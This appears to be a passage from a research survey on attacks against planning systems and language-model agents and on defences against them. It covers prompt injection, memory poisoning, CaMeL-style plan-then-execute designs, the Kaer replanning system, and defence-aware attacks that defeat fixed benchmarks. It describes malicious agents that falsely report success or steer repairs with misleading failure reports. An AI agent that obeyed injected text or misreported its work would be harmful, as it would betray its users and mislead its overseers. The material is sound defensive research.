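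*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) adds evidence that playing strength is a poor guide to robustness. It tested programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic, which also combine networks with search. Programs that were closely matched against each other were 28 percentage points apart when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. The experiment trained only one such opponent per program, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

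## Attacks on language-model agents before and after they form a plan

KataGo's programmers gave it the rules of Go, so no attacker can change what a move does. A language-model agent gets almost everything as text, including its goal and the descriptions of its actions. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it might plan to read the calendar and then write an email. Its only information about what the calendar and email tools do comes from short descriptions that someone else wrote.

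Instructions and data reach the model in the same form, so a sentence in a calendar entry can change what the agent does next. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an attacker puts instructions into material the model will process and the model follows them.

### Text that arrives before the plan and text that arrives later

The request, the tool descriptions and any stored memory together serve as a planning instance, because they supply the goal, the actions and part of the initial state. An attacker who alters them is attacking offline, before the agent plans. Everything the agent reads later arrives during execution.

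| Text | When the agent reads it | How an attacker's words could get there |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | before planning | the user pastes text from an attacker's website |
| Tool descriptions | before planning | the attacker supplies or edits a tool |
| Stored memory | before planning | the agent saved the text during an earlier task |
| Web pages, emails, tool results | during execution | the attacker writes the content |
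| Reports from other agents | during execution | the attacker controls an agent, or something it read |

Memory poisoning can affect an agent both during execution and before planning, since the attacker may plant a corrupted entry while the agent is carrying out one task, and the agent then reads it before planning the next. Li and colleagues list it among the threats to robots that keep a store of past experience, because one corrupted entry can cause unsafe behaviour repeatedly.

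The distinction between attacks before planning and attacks during execution disappears for an agent that plans one step at a time. Such an agent chooses each action after reading everything so far, so every tool result arrives before some of the planning. The defences below restore the distinction by making the agent commit to a plan early.

### Injected text as a hidden blockage

An attacker usually writes the injected text before the agent starts and takes no further part in the run. This makes the text more like a hidden blockage than an opponent who responds to each move. The attacker has to guess where the agent will go, and the text has no effect until the agent reaches it.

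Unlike a traveller who reaches a closed road and knows it is closed, an agent may read injected text without recognising it as an attack. A closed road only removes options, but injected text can add actions to the plan or replace the goal. Revising the plan therefore helps the traveller but may be how the attack harms the agent.

An attacker can also rehearse against a language-model agent, as an oblivious adversary does against a predictable traveller. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave an automated attacker up to ten trials against a defended web agent before the attacker had to settle on a page. Although the agent chose its words partly at random, a selection of the finished pages still worked on the same model in 96.6% of runs when the agent received a list of the page's buttons and links along with a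 screenshot, and in 98.3% when it saw only screenshots.

The same pages, unchanged, also worked on two other models with the same defences in 84% to 95% of runs, so the attacker doesn't need access to the target agent. The opponent trained to beat KataGo transferred far less well to other Go programs.

### Choosing the steps before reading anything untrusted

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and look for designs that limit the damage. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

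In plan-then-execute, one of their six patterns, the agent reads the user's request and writes a fixed list of tool calls before it looks at anything else. For the schedule request, the list is "read today's calendar" and "email the result to the boss's address". A malicious calendar entry can't add a third call or change the address, because the agent settled both before reading the entry. Software engineers call this property control-flow integrity.

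A stricter pattern splits the work between two models. A privileged model plans and can use tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. If the task needs an address from an email, the quarantined model finds it and stores it under a label. The privileged model then writes "send the message to the address under this label" without receiving the address itself.

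CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, develops this into a complete system. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model to extract it.
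4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people allowed to read it.
5. Before each tool call, it checks those labels against security policies and either allows or refuses the call.

The labels deal with a weakness of plan-then-execute. Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and write to him. The sequence of steps is correct and nobody can alter it, but an attacker who posts a false address in the channel will receive the message. A policy that forbids sending to an address from an untrusted source stops this, but it would also block the task when the address is genuine, unless someone made an exception.

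Because the whole program exists before any tool runs, a defender can also check it in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a network of states, much like the state space of a classical planner, and use standard verification software to look for a path that breaks a rule. In their example, a security team requires approval before anyone isolates a computer from the network. CaMeL alone would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, after running all the earlier ones. The advance check detects it before any step runs and sends the offending path back to the planning model, which can add the approval and try again. The check assumes that every loop could stop or repeat at any point, so it may reject some safe programs.

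### What a fixed plan leaves open

Fixing an agent's steps in advance doesn't control the data that passes through them. In the schedule example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a malicious calendar entry can still rewrite the body of the email, so the boss receives a message of the attacker's choosing from a trusted sender. This may matter more than an extra tool call would.

If the program contains branches, untrusted text can also influence which one runs. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this branch steering and don't count it as a violation, since the planner wrote every branch. An attacker may be able to choose among these branches but can't add new ones.

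A fixed plan also does not help if the attacker influenced the planner before it made the plan. Text that a user pastes into the request shapes the plan directly. Peters-Gill and colleagues' definition of control-flow integrity treats tool descriptions as trusted, so the guarantee does not cover malicious ones. These designs limit many online attacks to attempts to alter data, but they do not protect against offline attacks on the planning instance.

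When agents give each other work, an instruction injected while one agent is carrying out its plan can reach another agent before it plans. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. An orchestrator asked one agent for job applicants' details from a database, and asked another to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained an injected instruction, which the first two agents correctly treated as data. The orchestrator then put the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, based its plan on it, and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

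Every agent had followed its rules, but text that was execution-time data for the orchestrator became part of the planning instance for the agent below it. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that some user request will let untrusted text shape a plan whenever a team has more than one agent, at least one tool returns untrusted data, and agents can pass results along in their requests.

Their remedy gives each request two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planner has no access to the data channel. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with injected instructions. Across five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with the two channels.

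The 0.2% is about nine of 4,745 attacks, and all nine crossed from one agent to another in this way. The danger is probably greater than this rate suggests, because AgentDojo's attacks were not designed to exploit the boundary between agents.

### The cost in completed tasks

Reports differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes performance on AgentDojo as comparable with and without it. But when *SecureClaw* (2026) compared several defences on AgentDojo, an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The SecureClaw defence, which lets the agent choose each step as it goes, completed 59 of those tasks and let few attacks through.

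Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a team of agents on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The two-channel version lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. Better models seem to write plans that anticipate more, so these losses may keep shrinking.

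Some of the loss comes from incomplete tool descriptions rather than from security. A CaMeL planner has to write code that reads a tool's output before it has seen any of that output, and most tool descriptions don't give the format. Peters-Gill and colleagues added the formats by hand, as the original CaMeL evaluation had. A test that skipped this step would understate how well CaMeL can perform.

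Most of the remaining failures came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected in a tool result can add a step, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already has a branch for that case. In other failures, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The program above it, already written, continued with the wrong data.

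Adding branches to a plan lets it cover more contingencies, but also gives an attacker more places to try to steer the program. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the average plan for an agent that operates a computer through the screen had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. In 24 of the 40 branches, a language model's answer decided which path to take, so text on the screen might steer the program there.

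### Replanning without reading the failure report

The alternative is to start with a short plan and revise it when something goes wrong. This brings untrusted text back into planning, because the planner has to learn what went wrong from the agent that failed. If that agent is malicious, its explanation can contain instructions for the planner.

Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, designed a system for this situation. An orchestrator gives subtasks to specialised agents one at a time, and a language model plans and replans. The orchestrator, planner and tools are trusted, but the agents are not. Kaer restricts what a failing agent can do to the plan in several ways:

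- The agent reports its failure by picking from a list of conditions, such as "access denied" or "information not found". The planner sees the conditions and none of the agent's own words.
- The planner can change the plan only through seven operations. It can run a subtask again, reword its instructions, change its permissions, give it to another agent, add a subtask, remove one, or change which earlier outputs a subtask receives. Finished work stays as it is.
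- The orchestrator rejects any new plan that breaks the user's policies.
- Each task allows a limited number of repairs.

The main policy check is simple. If $K_j$ is the set of capabilities given to subtask $j$, a valid plan needs

$$K_j \subseteq C_{A_j} \cap C_T$$

where $C_{A_j}$ is what the assigned agent can do and $C_T$ is what the user has allowed for the whole task. Going beyond $C_T$ requires the user's explicit permission. A second check makes sure that each agent's output goes only to agents on an approved list, and a gateway blocks any tool call that the current subtask doesn't permit.

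Existing benchmarks rarely require replanning, so Mallick and colleagues wrote 14 tasks that do. In one, a document reader turns out to be broken. In another, a revenue figure appears only on a web page not mentioned in the request. They paired these tasks with 14 attacker goals, such as ending the task early or running a planted script. In every attack, the malicious agent was the one that reads files.

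The table shows the share of attacks each system blocked, then the share of ordinary tasks it completed. Each entry is based on 820 attack trials and 70 ordinary trials. Magentic-One is an undefended system that reads every agent's reply. ControlValve derives rules from the request before execution and enforces them on later steps.

| System | GPT-5.6-sol | GPT-5.6-terra | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
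| Kaer | 92.3% / 64.3% | 88.0% / 65.7% | 79.9% / 41.4% |
| Kaer with written failure reports | 75.7% / 74.3% | 76.3% / 60.0% | 72.3% / 51.4% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% / 54.3% | 80.4% / 34.3% | 78.7% / 54.3% |
| Magentic-One | 35.0% / 91.4% | 47.8% / 78.6% | 50.1% / 84.3% |

The second row isolates the effect of the fixed list, since the two versions of Kaer differ only in the information the planner receives about a failure. On GPT-5.6-sol, letting agents explain failures in writing raised the number of successful attacks from 63 to 199. The effect on ordinary tasks is less clear. Written reports helped on two models and hurt on the third, but each difference was only four to seven trials.

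Kaer solves substantially fewer tasks than Magentic-One. On both GPT models, it solved the same 8 of the 14 tasks and rarely solved the other six. Most of those six required a detail that no item on the list could convey, such as where the missing data was, so a planner that received only "information not found" had to guess where to look next.

### Attacks through reports of success

Most of the attacks that beat Kaer avoided replanning. The malicious agent reported success and put its instructions in the output, which the orchestrator passed to the next agent that needed it. That agent then followed the instructions using its own permissions. Kaer's restrictions didn't apply because no agent had reported a failure.

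An agent can also attack by doing nothing and reporting that it has finished. With GPT-5.6-sol, this attack succeeded in 34% of trials against Kaer. It never succeeded against Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads the replies and notices that the work is missing. Keeping untrusted text from the planner therefore protects it from instructions in that text, but also hides evidence that an agent hasn't done its work.

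Mallick and colleagues added a separate language-model call that is used to check whether each output reported as successful does what the subtask asked. If it doesn't, the call selects conditions from the same fixed list, and the planner receives only those conditions. Against an agent that always claimed success, this check raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 96.8% on both GPT models. It also raised the number of tasks DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed from 29 to 38 of 70, because that model's agents often reported success by mistake.

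The check reads the attacker's text, so an attacker could try to write text that makes it accept a bad output. Mallick and colleagues argue that this gains the attacker little, because Kaer would then only behave as it does without the check. But none of the 14 attacker goals targets the check, so the 96.8% figure may not hold against an attacker who knows about it.

### Steering repairs with permitted reports

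A malicious agent can still choose when to fail and what to report. It can report one or more of twelve conditions, in any combination, which allows 4,095 different reports. A written sentence would allow far more, but each report tends to lead to particular repairs, so an attacker who knows the design can choose a report that tends to lead to the repair it wants.

In one simple experiment, a malicious agent falsely claims that it lacks a necessary capability, so the planner gives the subtask to an agent that has it, which is the one the attacker wanted it to choose. The attack worked in 23% of trials on GPT-5.6-sol, compared with 91% against Magentic-One.

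Mallick and colleagues also describe a more gradual attack, which they say Kaer "constrains rather than prevents". An agent repeatedly reports problems with the information it received. The natural repair is to give it more, so it collects other agents' outputs that its subtask never needed. These repairs stay within the user's policy and don't trigger a request for permission. Once the agent stops receiving new information, it reports success.

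The planner can't detect this from the reports, because an honest agent with the same problem would send the same reports. Similarly, on the S–A–T map, a forged road closure notice and a real one lead to the same route. A defender would have to check whether the information really was missing.

Several things limit the damage. Every false report uses up one of the allowed repairs, and the planner may respond by removing the agent or giving its work to another. The attacker can't see the overall plan, so it doesn't know which response is likely. Even if the attack succeeds, the agent receives only outputs that the policies allow it to have. The amount of protection depends on how restrictive the policies are. Mallick and colleagues base their argument for it on the design and don't measure it.

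This attacker is adaptive in both senses. It chooses each report after seeing its latest instructions and inputs, like the adaptive adversary in theoretical work, and it has studied the defence. A web page written in advance can be designed with the defence in mind, but its content stays the same after the first repair.

### Authorising new subgoals as they appear

Kaer's policy checks cover one subtask at a time, along with the destination of its output, but some harm comes only from a combination of steps. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent repairing a failed software release. The agent may select a new version that nobody has reviewed, and it may direct customers' traffic to the selected version, but it must not do both without a review in between. A list of permitted actions can't express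 this rule, because directing the traffic is allowed only if the version has been reviewed.

Their system begins with a contract that the user approves. The contract lists the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden states, the resources the agent may use and any outstanding duties, such as the review. Whenever the agent wants to add a subgoal, replace one or delegate it, it must submit the change in a structured form. A separate checker then decides whether the change stays within the contract. For sequences of actions, the condition is

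$$K_{\text{new}} \subseteq K_{\text{parent}} \cap t^{-1}L$$

Here $L$ is the set of sequences the contract permits, $t$ is what the agent has already done, and $t^{-1}L$ is the set of ways it may continue. $K_{\text{new}}$ and $K_{\text{parent}}$ are the sets of continuations that the new subgoal and its parent goal allow, respectively. A new subgoal can therefore narrow but not widen what the agent may do next, whatever reasons the agent writes for the change.

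The system checks again immediately before each action. If the policy or a relevant fact has changed since the system approved the plan, the approval lapses and the agent has to apply again. Without this second check, an attacker could wait for approval and then change the conditions that justified it.

Zhu and Wang tested the system on 48 pairs of cases, each with one version that stayed within the task and one that drifted outside it. The system completed all 48 legitimate cases and stopped all 48 drifted ones, 38 of them before the agent took any action that the contract covers. A plain list of permitted actions allowed 33 of the drifted cases to reach a forbidden state.

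A simpler check that tracked past actions and examined the planned continuation also prevented all 33, but it let through 11 other drifted cases. These used too many resources, relied on outdated approvals or combined subgoals without the required evidence. Most of the improvement over the plain list therefore comes from tracking past actions.

These results show that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't give a success rate for real agents, because Zhu and Wang constructed the cases themselves and no language model took part. The guarantee holds only if the contract is correct and every important action passes through the checker. Turning an ordinary request into such a contract is a separate problem, and an attacker who could influence that step would again be attacking the planning instance.

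### Fixed test suites and defence-aware attackers

Most published figures for agent defences come from fixed collections of attacks, written before the defence existed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and attempts to get forbidden material from a model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks redesigned for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that rely on carefully worded instructions to the model had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but they let through more than 95% of the redesigned ones.

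Zhang and colleagues make a similar comparison for web agents. They counted an attack as successful if the agent completed the attacker's task, such as entering login details or downloading a file. The table shows three defences. SnapGuard looks for suspicious screenshots, DeAction checks whether each proposed action fits the user's task, and In-Context Defense shows the agent examples of sensible refusals.

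| Defence | What the agent sees | Fixed attacks | Defence-aware attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | page elements and screenshots | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | screenshots only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | page elements and screenshots | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| DeAction | screenshots only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | page elements and screenshots | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| In-Context Defense | screenshots only | 36.9% | 69.8% |

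Without a defence, the fixed attacks succeeded about 90% of the time. SnapGuard looked by far the strongest defence against them, but largely because the test pages happened to be plain. Nearly all its alarms came from a measure of how visually complicated the page was. Most of its protection disappeared once the attacker could adjust the pages.

The other defences in the study barely reduced the success of even the fixed attacks. Several defences had cut success to nearly zero on an older collection of attacks, but there the malicious request was visible on the page. Zhang and colleagues' pages looked like ordinary notices and hid where their buttons led. A fixed suite whose attacks are easy to spot can therefore overstate how well a defence works, even against attackers who don't adapt to it.

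Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their own attack pages, and the attacks' success rate fell from about 90% to zero. But the retrained detector raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for the agent that received only screenshots, and on 77% for the other agent. The success rates before retraining match those for the fixed pages, so the test appears to have used attacks the detector had already been trained on. KataGo's developers had a similar early success when they trained it on the ring attack, but that success lasted only until someone retrained the attacker.

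CaMeL's result of zero successful attacks out of 629 also comes from a fixed suite. The case for CaMeL rests mainly on its structure, which limits what injected text can do however persuasive it is. An attacker who knows the defence would therefore target what the structure doesn't cover, such as the program's branches, the data inside permitted steps and the tool descriptions. Errors in the software are another target. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter can fail to track untrusted influence when a value depends on which branch the program took, and that their two-channel version inherits the flaw.

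The suite's attacks may also be too weak to distinguish good defences from bad ones. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any added defence, so adding CaMeL could not improve its score. They warn that this does not show immunity, because attackers who adapted their attempts in a large public competition got past every frontier model tested.

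## Defences before departure and during execution

Unlike a language-model agent, a planner with an explicit model gives its owner a precise list of facts and actions to check before departure. Vie and colleagues left defences to future work, but most of the attacks on such planners have a natural counter. Each counter is narrow, however. An agent that handles surprises well, for example, may still drive to the wrong town if nothing unexpected happens on the way.

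### Checking the instance

Some tampering is visible in the instance itself. The templates and objects in the cargo swap yield twenty grounded actions, so if the planner receives only eighteen, something has removed two. Vie and colleagues deleted their actions while Fast Downward was converting each task into its internal form. Repeating that step on a trusted computer and comparing the two lists would have exposed every deletion. (Counting alone isn't enough on larger tasks, because planners also discard actions they can prove useless.)

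This comparison finds edits to a file. It doesn't help if the attacker has broken the loading equipment at San Francisco, since the shorter list is then correct. It also misses a false fact in the initial state, such as a wrong stock level in a chemical plant's database. To catch that, someone has to compare the database with a source the attacker doesn't control, for example by measuring what is in the tanks.

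The second source has to be independent of the first. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting any one source. The attacker then corrupts both sources 1% of the time if they are independent, but 10% of the time if one copies the other. Google Maps copied Waze's false accidents, so a driver who checked Waze against Google Maps would have found the same accidents in both.

### Comparing a plan with earlier plans

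If a delivery from S to T has cost 2 every day for a year and today's plan costs 3, it makes sense to find out why before setting off. This comparison needs no second source, and it flags both real and forged closures but doesn't distinguish between them.

An alarm based on plan cost can miss several attacks. A blockage the planner doesn't know about leaves the planned cost at 2. A forged notice that a closed road is open can make the plan look unusually cheap, so the alarm should react to low costs as well as high ones. An attacker who wants to intercept the agent may push it onto a different route of equal cost. The edits that Vallati and Chrpa used to slow planners down left the solutions unchanged, but recording planning time would make the 34-fold increase easy to notice.

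Ordinary variation can also hide an attack. If a planner breaks ties at random, as Fast Downward did on the Data-network tasks, the defender needs many runs on clean instances to learn what is normal. An optimal planner avoids this problem but takes longer. If nobody has solved a task before, the defender has no history to compare with.

### Fortifying links in advance

A defender who expects real removals can protect some links beforehand, by guarding a bridge or installing a second crane. The choice is hard because the attacker will respond to it. Operations researchers describe the situation with defender–attacker–defender models, in which the defender protects some links, the attacker removes others, and the defender's agent then takes the best route left:

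$$\min_{|F| \le f} \;\; \max_{\substack{|R| \le k \\ R \cap F = \emptyset}} \;\; \min_{P \text{ avoids } R} \; \text{cost}(P)$$

Here $F$ is the set of at most $f$ protected links, $R$ is the set of at most $k$ removed links, and $P$ is the agent's route. The two inner levels are the interdiction problem. In the outer level, the defender chooses $F$ to minimise the harm from the attacker's best response.

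The table works this out for the S–A–T map, where the agent sees all removals before it leaves.

| Protected roads | Cost after 1 removal | Cost after 2 removals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | no route |
| A–T | 3 | no route |
| S–T | 3 | 3 |
| S–A and A–T | 2 | 2 |

Although A–T is one of the two most damaging roads to lose, protecting it alone achieves nothing because the attacker closes S–A instead. If the attacker can remove two roads, the best single road to protect is S–T, which the agent doesn't normally use. Protecting every link of one route ensures that the agent's cost never exceeds the cost of that route. In the cargo swap, protecting the six actions of plane 1's round trip keeps the cost at 6 whatever else the attacker deletes.

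Protection can reduce the damage only if it covers at least one link in the attacker's current best attack, since otherwise the attacker can still carry out that attack. The defender can therefore avoid trying every combination of links by finding the best attack, trying to protect each of its links in turn, and repeating, much like the exact search for vital links.

This still takes many interdiction calculations, and each may be hard. On a road network, the question "can $f$ protected links keep the cost below $h$?" has the form "there is an $F$ such that, for every $R$, a quick check succeeds". Stackelberg planning with short plans has the same form. If the agent has to solve a planning problem instead of finding a shortest route, the check is no longer quick, and the question gains another level.

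The formula also assumes that the agent sees the removals. If S–T is protected but the attacker secretly blocks A–T, an agent that heads for A can still reach T by the protected road, but the detour raises its total from 3 to 5.

### Errors that replanning never discovers

*Fault Tolerant Planning* (Domshlak, 2013) describes ordinary planning combined with replanning in unexpected situations as a popular and effective way to control autonomous systems. But if the agent's observations never contradict its model, it never replans.

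A forged notice that A–T is closed keeps the agent away from A, the only place where it could discover that the notice is false. If a forged notice instead leads the agent to believe that a closed road is open, the agent goes there and finds it closed. Replanning therefore corrects false claims that something is possible more reliably than false claims that something is impossible.

A false goal is worse because monitoring and replanning don't correct it. If an attacker changes the destination of cargo 1 from New York to Phoenix, the plane loads, flies and unloads as expected, and the final check confirms that the cargo is in Phoenix. Any new plan would also lead to Phoenix. The surprise score on LeWorldModel did not detect an altered goal image for the same reason. Plan-then-execute designs and Kaer also treat the user's original request as trusted. To catch a false goal, someone has to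 confirm it with the person who set it.

An agent could test a suspicious closure by driving to A anyway. The journey costs 2 if the notice is false and 5 if it is true. If $p$ is the probability that the notice is false, the average cost is $5 - 3p$, which is lower than the direct road's cost of 3 only if $p$ is above two thirds. Calling someone in A would usually be a better test.

### The cautious route

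An agent can defend against online attacks by allowing for possible closures when it chooses its first step. On the S–A–T map, an agent that takes the shortest route and replans when it meets a closure travels a distance of 2 if nobody attacks and 5 if the attacker blocks A–T. An agent that takes the direct road travels 3 in both cases. An attacker who can remove only one road can't do better by closing the direct road, because the agent would see the closure at S and go through A, a distance of 2.

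The direct road is the answer to a worst-case planning problem. Tollund and Torralba (2026), in *Dominance Pruning and Heuristics in Optimal Adversarial Non-Deterministic Planning*, study such problems for planners in general. Each action may have several outcomes, an opponent chooses among them, and the agent wants the policy (a rule that assigns an action to each state) with the lowest worst-case cost. The value of a state is 0 at the goal, infinite if the agent has no action left, and otherwise

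$$V(s) = \min_{a} \Bigl[\, c(a) + \max_{o} \bigl( c(o) + V(s_o) \bigr) \Bigr]$$

where $c(a)$ is the cost of action $a$, $c(o)$ is any extra cost of outcome $o$, and $s_o$ is the state it leads to.

Driving from S to A costs 1. If A–T is open, the rest of the journey costs 1. If it is closed, going back and taking the direct road costs 4. The opponent picks the worse outcome, so going through A costs $1 + \max(1, 4) = 5$. The direct road costs 3, so the agent takes it.

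The guarantee adds one unit to every journey without an attack. If the attacker blocks A–T with probability $q$, the shortest route averages $2 + 3q$ units, so caution lowers the average only when $q$ is above one third. With two removals, however, the attacker can close S–T at the start and A–T later, so no choice of route guarantees that the agent arrives.

Tollund and Torralba require policies that never return to the same state, because an opponent who can send the agent round a loop once can do it forever. Driving from S to A and back doesn't break this rule, since the agent is in a different state once it knows that A–T is closed. They require the policy to be optimal only in the worst case, so if the opponent plays badly, the agent may still incur the full guaranteed cost when a lower-cost continuation was available. They suggest computing the guarantee first and improving the rest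 of the policy in whatever time remains.

To speed up the search, they fix one outcome for each action and use an ordinary planner's estimate for the simpler problem. This can't overestimate the true worst-case cost, because removing an opponent's options never helps the opponent. The accuracy of the estimate depends on which outcomes they fix. On the S–A–T map, assuming that A–T is open gives 2, while assuming that it is closed gives 3, the exact answer. They also skip any state or outcome that another makes irrelevant.

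Even so, worst-case planning takes a lot of computation. In one of Tollund and Torralba's test domains, an engineer updates a network's routers in batches and an opponent chooses the order within each batch. A basic search solved 283 of 858 problems within 30 minutes, and the best combinations of techniques solved 395. In another domain, a courier delivers food that is free if it comes late, so the customer orders from whichever restaurants will cause the most delay. There the basic search solved 62 of 90 problems, and none of the new techniques solved more. Tollund and Torralba wrote both domains because they considered the existing test problems poor.

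### Plans that survive a limited number of faults

A worst-case planner may find that no policy works, since an opponent with unlimited power can often stop the agent altogether. Fault-tolerant planning instead assumes that at most $k$ failures will occur. *Fault Tolerant Planning* (2004), an earlier paper with the same main title as Domshlak's, introduced plans of this kind. They are more robust than a plan that works only if nothing fails, but less robust than one that can handle any number of failures.

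In Domshlak's version, each action has an intended effect and may have faulty ones. A $k$-plan is a policy that reaches the goal in every execution with at most $k$ faults. Domshlak's example is a robot on a map with five roads. The two roads out of the start are safe, but a move along any of the other three may cause a flat tyre. It starts without a spare, and two places near the start have one spare each. These are the plans when no tyre actually goes flat:

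| Faults the plan survives | What the robot does | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | drives straight to the goal | 3 |
| 1 | picks up the spare on its way | 4 |
| 2 | fetches the other spare first, then picks up the one on its way | 7 |

Protecting the plan against one fault adds a single action, because the spare lies on the robot's route, but protecting it against two faults makes it more than twice as long.

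A fault-tolerant plan guarantees that the agent arrives, but doesn't limit the journey's cost. On the S–A–T map, driving to A and turning back if A–T is closed already survives one fault, at a cost of 5. If the road from S to A were one-way, the same plan would strand the agent at A if A–T were closed, and only the direct road would survive a fault. So fault-tolerant planning is most useful against attacks that exploit steps the agent can't undo.

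Deciding whether a plan exists that works despite any number of failures is EXPTIME-complete. The extra computation is modest in theory if each action has only one intended effect, because deciding whether a $k$-plan exists is then in PSPACE, like ordinary planning. If the executions are also short and $k$ is fixed, the problem is in NP. Domshlak uses this connection to ordinary planning by translating fault-tolerant tasks into ordinary ones. The translated task keeps a separate copy of the world for each number of faults so far, and the planner has to reach the goal in every copy.

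Domshlak tested the translation on 30 grids with unsafe roads and scattered spare tyres. Within ten minutes, Fast Downward either found a plan or proved that none existed for all 30 grids with one fault, 27 with two and 28 with four. A planner built for uncertain outcomes did the same for only 8 of the 30 grids with one fault. Finding ordinary plans for the same grids took almost no time.

The defender has to choose $k$, and an attacker may exceed it. Pineda et al. (2013), in *Fault-Tolerant Planning Under Uncertainty*, found that an agent could perform almost optimally even after more than $k$ faults if it kept planning during execution. However, their faults were runtime errors, which are not timed to do the most harm. An attacker who knows $k$ can save removal $k + 1$ for a point from which the agent cannot recover.

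Faults and attacks can also differ in how long they last. If a fault makes an action fail once, the agent may try again. But a road closed by an attacker stays closed, so a defender has to write the closure into the faulty effect. Otherwise, the plan may rely on a second attempt that can't succeed.

### Opponents who interfere at every step

Some opponents can interfere as often as they like, as in robot football, where the other team moves whenever the agent does. Jensen, Veloso and Bowling (2001), in *OBDD-Based Optimistic and Strong Cyclic Adversarial Planning*, looked for plans that still reach the goal. A strong plan gets closer to the goal with every possible outcome. A strong cyclic plan may loop, but it reaches the goal as long as the loops eventually end. An opponent might be able to keep a loop going forever, so the researchers defined a stricter kind, the strong cyclic adversarial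 plan.

In their example, the agent and the opponent each choose plus or minus at the same time, and the agent advances only if the signs differ. It can go through either of two states, F and U. Matching signs leave the agent where it is, except that two minuses in U send it to a dead end.

The agent can't risk choosing minus in U, so it must always choose plus. The opponent can predict this and choose plus as well, which keeps the agent in U forever. An ordinary strong cyclic plan allows the route through U, but an adversarial one excludes it. In F, both signs are safe, so the agent can toss a coin to choose between them and has an even chance of advancing on each turn, whatever the opponent does.

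The guarantee depends on the coin. An agent that always chose plus in F would get stuck there too, and so would an agent whose opponent could see the coin before choosing. The guarantee also doesn't limit how long the agent can stay in F. After ten turns, the agent is still there about one time in a thousand, and the worst-case cost is infinite by Tollund and Torralba's measure.

Jensen and colleagues also tested longer versions of this problem. The adversarial plans took about twice as long to compute as ordinary strong cyclic plans and were about twice as large. The largest problem, with 65,536 states, took under 32 seconds to solve on a computer of the time. With an ordinary strong cyclic plan, the agent's worst-case chance of reaching the goal in a problem with $N$ states was below $(2/3)^{N/2 - 1}$, which is about 6% for 16 states.

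Tossing a coin can slow the agent down when nobody is trying to stop it. If the other side always happened to choose minus, an agent that always chose plus would pass through F immediately, while one that tossed a coin would need two turns on average.

### Training against interference

Robots that learn to walk in simulation usually have no explicit plan. They learn a policy by trial and error through reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that work well. An attacker, a gust of wind or a worn motor may make the robot move differently from what the policy specifies.

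In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) trained policies alongside an adversary in two ways. In one, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$, like a sudden push. In the other, the agent carries out a blend of the two actions, $(1 - \alpha)a + \alpha\bar{a}$, like a constant force. There is always an optimal policy against replacement that makes no random choices, but the agent may do better against blending by choosing at random. They reported that their training improved performance even when no adversary interfered.

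Later results cast doubt on that last finding. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with TD3, a standard learning algorithm, and with a new method of its own. The attacks in the paper add a limited disturbance to each action but never replace it. The table gives the average score without an attack, then under the strongest attack tested. The middle column uses whichever of the two 2019 versions scored higher.

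| Simulated robot | TD3 | Tessler and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

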